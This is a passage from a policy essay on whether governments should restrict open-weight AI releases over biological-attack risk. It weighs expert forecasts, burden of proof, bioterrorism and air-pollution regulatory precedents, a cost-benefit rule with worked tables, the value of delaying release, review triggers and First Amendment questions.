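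This reply is right about the consequences of a decision, but a decision doesn't have to rest on a probability estimate. An official may follow a general rule, such as leaving publishers alone unless someone shows a specific danger, because officials who estimate each case separately would make worse mistakes or favour their friends. Such a rule also implies a probability, but the case for it doesn't depend on believing that probability for any particular model. Stating a number can mislead readers, who may take 0.3% for a measurement. The best argument for stating it is that critics can then challenge it, as titotal and Bouchard did with the LEAP figure.

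Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply differently in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used such demands to delay action. They propose that governments start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents and document tests. Companies hold much of the relevant information, so it may take a long time to emerge if governments don't ask for it.

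Some people who doubt the forecasts also want better reporting. Farahany writes that Ho, who thinks the evidence supports neither openness nor closure, has proposed a system like the one drug regulators use to collect reports of side effects. This would work well for frequent harms such as fraud or synthetic abuse images, but badly for epidemics, because the first serious incident reported might be the catastrophe itself. Regulators can also withdraw a drug after bad reports, but nobody can recall weights that have been downloaded. To be useful against biological attacks, the system would have to collect reports of foiled plots and near misses, which governments often keep secret.

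Requiring observed harm before restricting a model's weights favours release, while requiring proof of safety before release would favour closure just as strongly, because no test can show that a model will never help an attacker. Neither side can prove its case beyond doubt with the present evidence, so requiring one of them to do so can decide the outcome before anyone looks at a forecast. Splitting the burden seems more sensible. The developer would have to supply test results, which only it can easily produce, and the government would have to show that those results justify any restrictions it wants to impose.

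### Two precedents

Other regulators have used expert probabilities for decades, with mixed success. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack. The model multiplied probabilities along a long chain of events, from the attackers' choice of agent to the number of casualties, and experts supplied many of the inputs. The National Research Council reviewed the model in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and advised against using it for decisions until the department had corrected the model's faults.

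Some of the faults the committee found were avoidable: mathematical mistakes, more complexity than the evidence could support, and documentation too poor for outsiders to reproduce the results. The deeper problem was that the model treated terrorists' choices as chance events with fixed probabilities. Suppose that attackers choose weapon A 80% of the time and weapon B 20% of the time, and that B is half as likely to work. If a new treatment makes A useless, a model with fixed choices predicts that successful attacks will fall by 89%. If everyone who would have used A switches to B instead, they fall by only 44%.

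The US Environmental Protection Agency had a better experience when it asked 12 leading experts how many deaths a small reduction in fine particles, a form of air pollution, would prevent. *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact of Changes in Ambient Fine Particulate Matter in the U.S.* (Roman, Walker and colleagues, 2008) reports that the experts tended to expect larger benefits than the agency had assumed, with a wider range of uncertainty. In its 2006 analysis of a new air-quality standard, the agency published the experts' estimates beside those from long-term studies of large groups of people.

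Morgan's 2014 paper on the uses and abuses of elicitation helps explain the difference. Morgan thinks experts can make informed predictions about facts that depend on natural science and well-tested models, but is more doubtful the more the answer depends on how people and societies behave. Climate scientists can sensibly estimate the temperature in 150 years for a given amount of greenhouse gases, but Morgan would not ask anyone to predict the price of natural gas in 25 years. The particle experts could draw on many studies to judge how lungs and hearts respond to pollution. The bioterrorism experts had few cases to study, and would-be attackers could read about the defences and change their plans.

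The expert estimates from the air-pollution elicitation informed the published account of benefits but did not determine the limit, because the law requires the agency to set such standards to protect health without weighing the costs. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it no longer considered the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable, after reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Regulators kept using the method to find weak points in reactors, alongside engineering rules that apply whatever the estimated risk.

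Forecasts about open-weight models resemble both precedents. Trials can partly answer how much a model helps a beginner culture cells, which is a factual question like the effect of particles on the heart. How many people will attempt an attack, and whether they will use an open model or bypass a closed model's safeguards, depends on people who adapt. Assuming that a ban would stop all the attackers a panel expects to use open models would repeat the mistake in the 2006 model.

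### Weighing a release

For someone who accepts the numbers, the basic decision rule is short. Restrict a release if

Δp × H > B

where Δp is the annual probability of the harm that the release adds, H is the size of the harm in money, and B is the yearly benefit lost by restricting. The rule counts only what the release adds on each side. If a similar open model is already available, Δp is small, but so is B, since most people who would benefit can use the other model.

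Because the main studies forecast what AI capabilities would do and not what openness would do, Δp has to be split:

Δp = r × s

Here r is the rise in risk from the capability, and s is the share of that rise that happens only because the weights are public. The next table shows the expected harm that a release adds per year if risk rises fivefold, as in the 2025 survey's virology scenario, and an epidemic costs $1 trillion (100,000 deaths at $10 million each). It uses the median and the middle half of the laboratory-trial panel's baseline forecasts.

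| Baseline risk per year | Rise (r) | If s is 1% | If s is 10% | If s is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.02 points | $2 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| 0.3% | 1.2 points | $120 million | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |
| 1% | 4 points | $400 million | $4 billion | $20 billion |

The largest amount is 10,000 times the smallest. If the release would bring $1 billion a year in benefits, the rule favours restriction in four of the nine cases. With the median forecast, it favours restriction if s is above about 8%, and with the forecast at the upper end, if s is above 2.5%. At the lower end, the whole rise is valued at only $200 million a year, which is less than the benefits, so no value of s would justify a restriction.

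In the earlier invented example for estimating marginal risk, s was 45%. It fell to 11% when public weights were hard to use, and to zero when most attackers could defeat the closed model's safeguards. All three values are plausible, and they fall on both sides of 8%, so a government could accept the median expert's forecast and still not know whether to restrict the release.

The fivefold rise is probably too high for this purpose, because it also reflects faster AI progress in general. With a twofold rise, the median forecaster's break-even share would be 33%. The assumed harm of 100,000 deaths is probably too low, because that is the smallest epidemic that counts. If epidemics above that size killed 1.1 million people on average, as in the middle row of the earlier table on fat tails, the break-even share with a fivefold rise would fall to less than 1%. Each adjustment is about as large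 as the disagreement it is meant to resolve.

The benefits are uncertain too. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports the Business Software Alliance's claim that open models lower AI costs across many industries. Economists could estimate such savings, but it is much harder to put a monetary value on independent safety research or a hospital's ability to keep its data on site. A trade group has an interest in a high estimate of B, just as a company selling access to closed models has an interest in a high estimate of Δp.

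If another developer will publish an equally capable model in six months, a restriction prevents only six months of added risk and gives up only six months of benefits. A shorter lag reduces both by about the same proportion, so it has little effect on which is larger. It does affect whether the restriction is worth a large legal and administrative effort.

The answer changes more if some attackers can still get the models despite a restriction. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese, so a rule that bound only American developers could deprive Americans of the benefits without keeping such models from attackers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that China's government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. If a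 restriction kept a model from only half of the attackers who would otherwise have used it, the median forecaster's break-even share would double to about 17%.

### The value of waiting

The rule as written treats the decision as final, although a developer can publish withheld weights later. Suppose a new model would bring $1 billion a year in benefits for two years, after which better models replace it. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it adds $12 billion a year in expected harm. The average added harm is therefore $0.6 billion a year, which is less than the benefits, so the rule favours immediate release. A six-month trial would reveal whether the model is dangerous.

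| | Release now | Wait for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $0.80 billion | $1.43 billion |
| Hosted model | $1.63 billion | $1.43 billion |

The amounts are the expected net benefits over two years. Waiting gives 1.5 years of benefits if the model turns out to be safe, which has a 95% chance. Releasing a hosted model immediately is better than waiting, because the company can withdraw it after six months if the trial goes badly. With open weights it is better to wait, even though the forecast and the benefits are the same. The example assumes that a dangerous model does equal harm in both forms, so the difference is due entirely to the ability to withdraw it.

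This supports delaying an open release while a useful test is under way, even if the forecast may be wrong, as long as the test doesn't take too long. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile if the trial lasts more than about 14 months, and the 2025 laboratory trial took over a year of work. A delay also has no value if nobody runs the test, so a government that imposes a delay should know what it expects to learn and when.

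### What different decisions require

How good a forecast has to be depends on the decision it informs, because a mistake does much more harm in some decisions than in others.

| Decision | Cost if the forecast is wrong | What the forecast must show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Some wasted research money | Which unknowns affect the risk most |
| Setting a trigger for review | Weeks of delay for safe models | Which abilities could raise the risk a lot |
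| Requiring safeguards | Compliance costs and some lost usefulness | That the safeguard cuts the risk by enough under most forecasts |
| Forbidding release | Everything the release would have added | That this release adds more harm than benefit |

Existing forecasts are good enough for choosing tests. They suggest measuring how well beginners do laboratory work with new models and collecting better data on attempted attacks. If the forecasts are wrong, the main loss is money that researchers could have spent on something else.

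A model's measured ability should trigger review, and forecasts should be used to decide where to set the threshold. A trigger based on a forecast date would be dangerous, since the median expert in the 2025 survey predicted that AI would match top virologists more than five years later than it did. A rule tied to the test would have started reviews as soon as a model reached that level. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose tiers based on measured ability in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, with stricter release conditions for more capable models. They note that OpenAI tested gpt-oss and decided to publish it without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published similar models with no comparable tests. A common trigger would at least hold all three companies to the same procedure.

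On this reasoning, the reported exemption of open models from the US review is hard to defend. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the reasons for reviewing a closed model apply equally to an open one. A common objection is that review would be pointless because users can remove the safeguards that reviewers approve. MacCarthy replies that people can remove closed models' safeguards too. This reply understates the difference, because a company can watch for such attempts and close accounts. But the objection is a reason to review an open model with its safeguards removed, and to do so before publication, when the result can still affect the release. A review of up to 30 days would be a small burden compared with the risks in most of the table above.

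Justifying a requirement for safeguards takes more evidence, but mostly about relative effects, on which forecasters agree more than they do on totals. The strongest candidates work regardless of where an attacker gets help. For example, screening DNA orders would hinder someone using an open model, a closed one or a textbook. However, the 2025 survey supports screening only as part of a package that included keeping frontier weights closed. The case for safeguards on the open models themselves, such as filtering hazardous material out of the training data, depends more on technical tests than on forecasts, because the main question is whether the safeguards survive determined tampering.

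Forbidding a release requires the strongest justification of any restriction, and in the United States the law may demand even more. Courts are very reluctant to let the government block speech before publication. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions to machines, unlike source code, which programmers also use to express ideas to one another. Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are protected speech and thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. If courts did treat weights as speech, a government would have trouble defending a ban with a median forecast when a quarter of the panel gave estimates at least 60 times lower.

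To be justified, a ban would also have to work. MacCarthy argues that the government could act through hosting sites and cloud companies, which most users depend on. This would stop ordinary businesses and many casual misusers, but probably not a capable group that had obtained a copy elsewhere. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks that controls can help only if they are applied at the right points. In June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to two of Anthropic's hosted models, the company complied by switching them off for every customer in the world, which no developer of an open model could have done.

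No published forecast meets the standard for a ban, since none estimates how much harm a particular open release would add. A stronger case for restricting a specific model could start with tests showing that the most dangerous version an attacker could make is a large advance over every available open model, and with a laboratory trial in which that version greatly improved beginners' results. Separate panels, including known sceptics, would then forecast the harm with and without the model's release. If even the sceptics' forecasts put the added harm above the benefits, the usual disagreement between panels would no longer be a reason against a ban. The ban should also lapse once an equally capable open model is available elsewhere, because it would then prevent very little harm.
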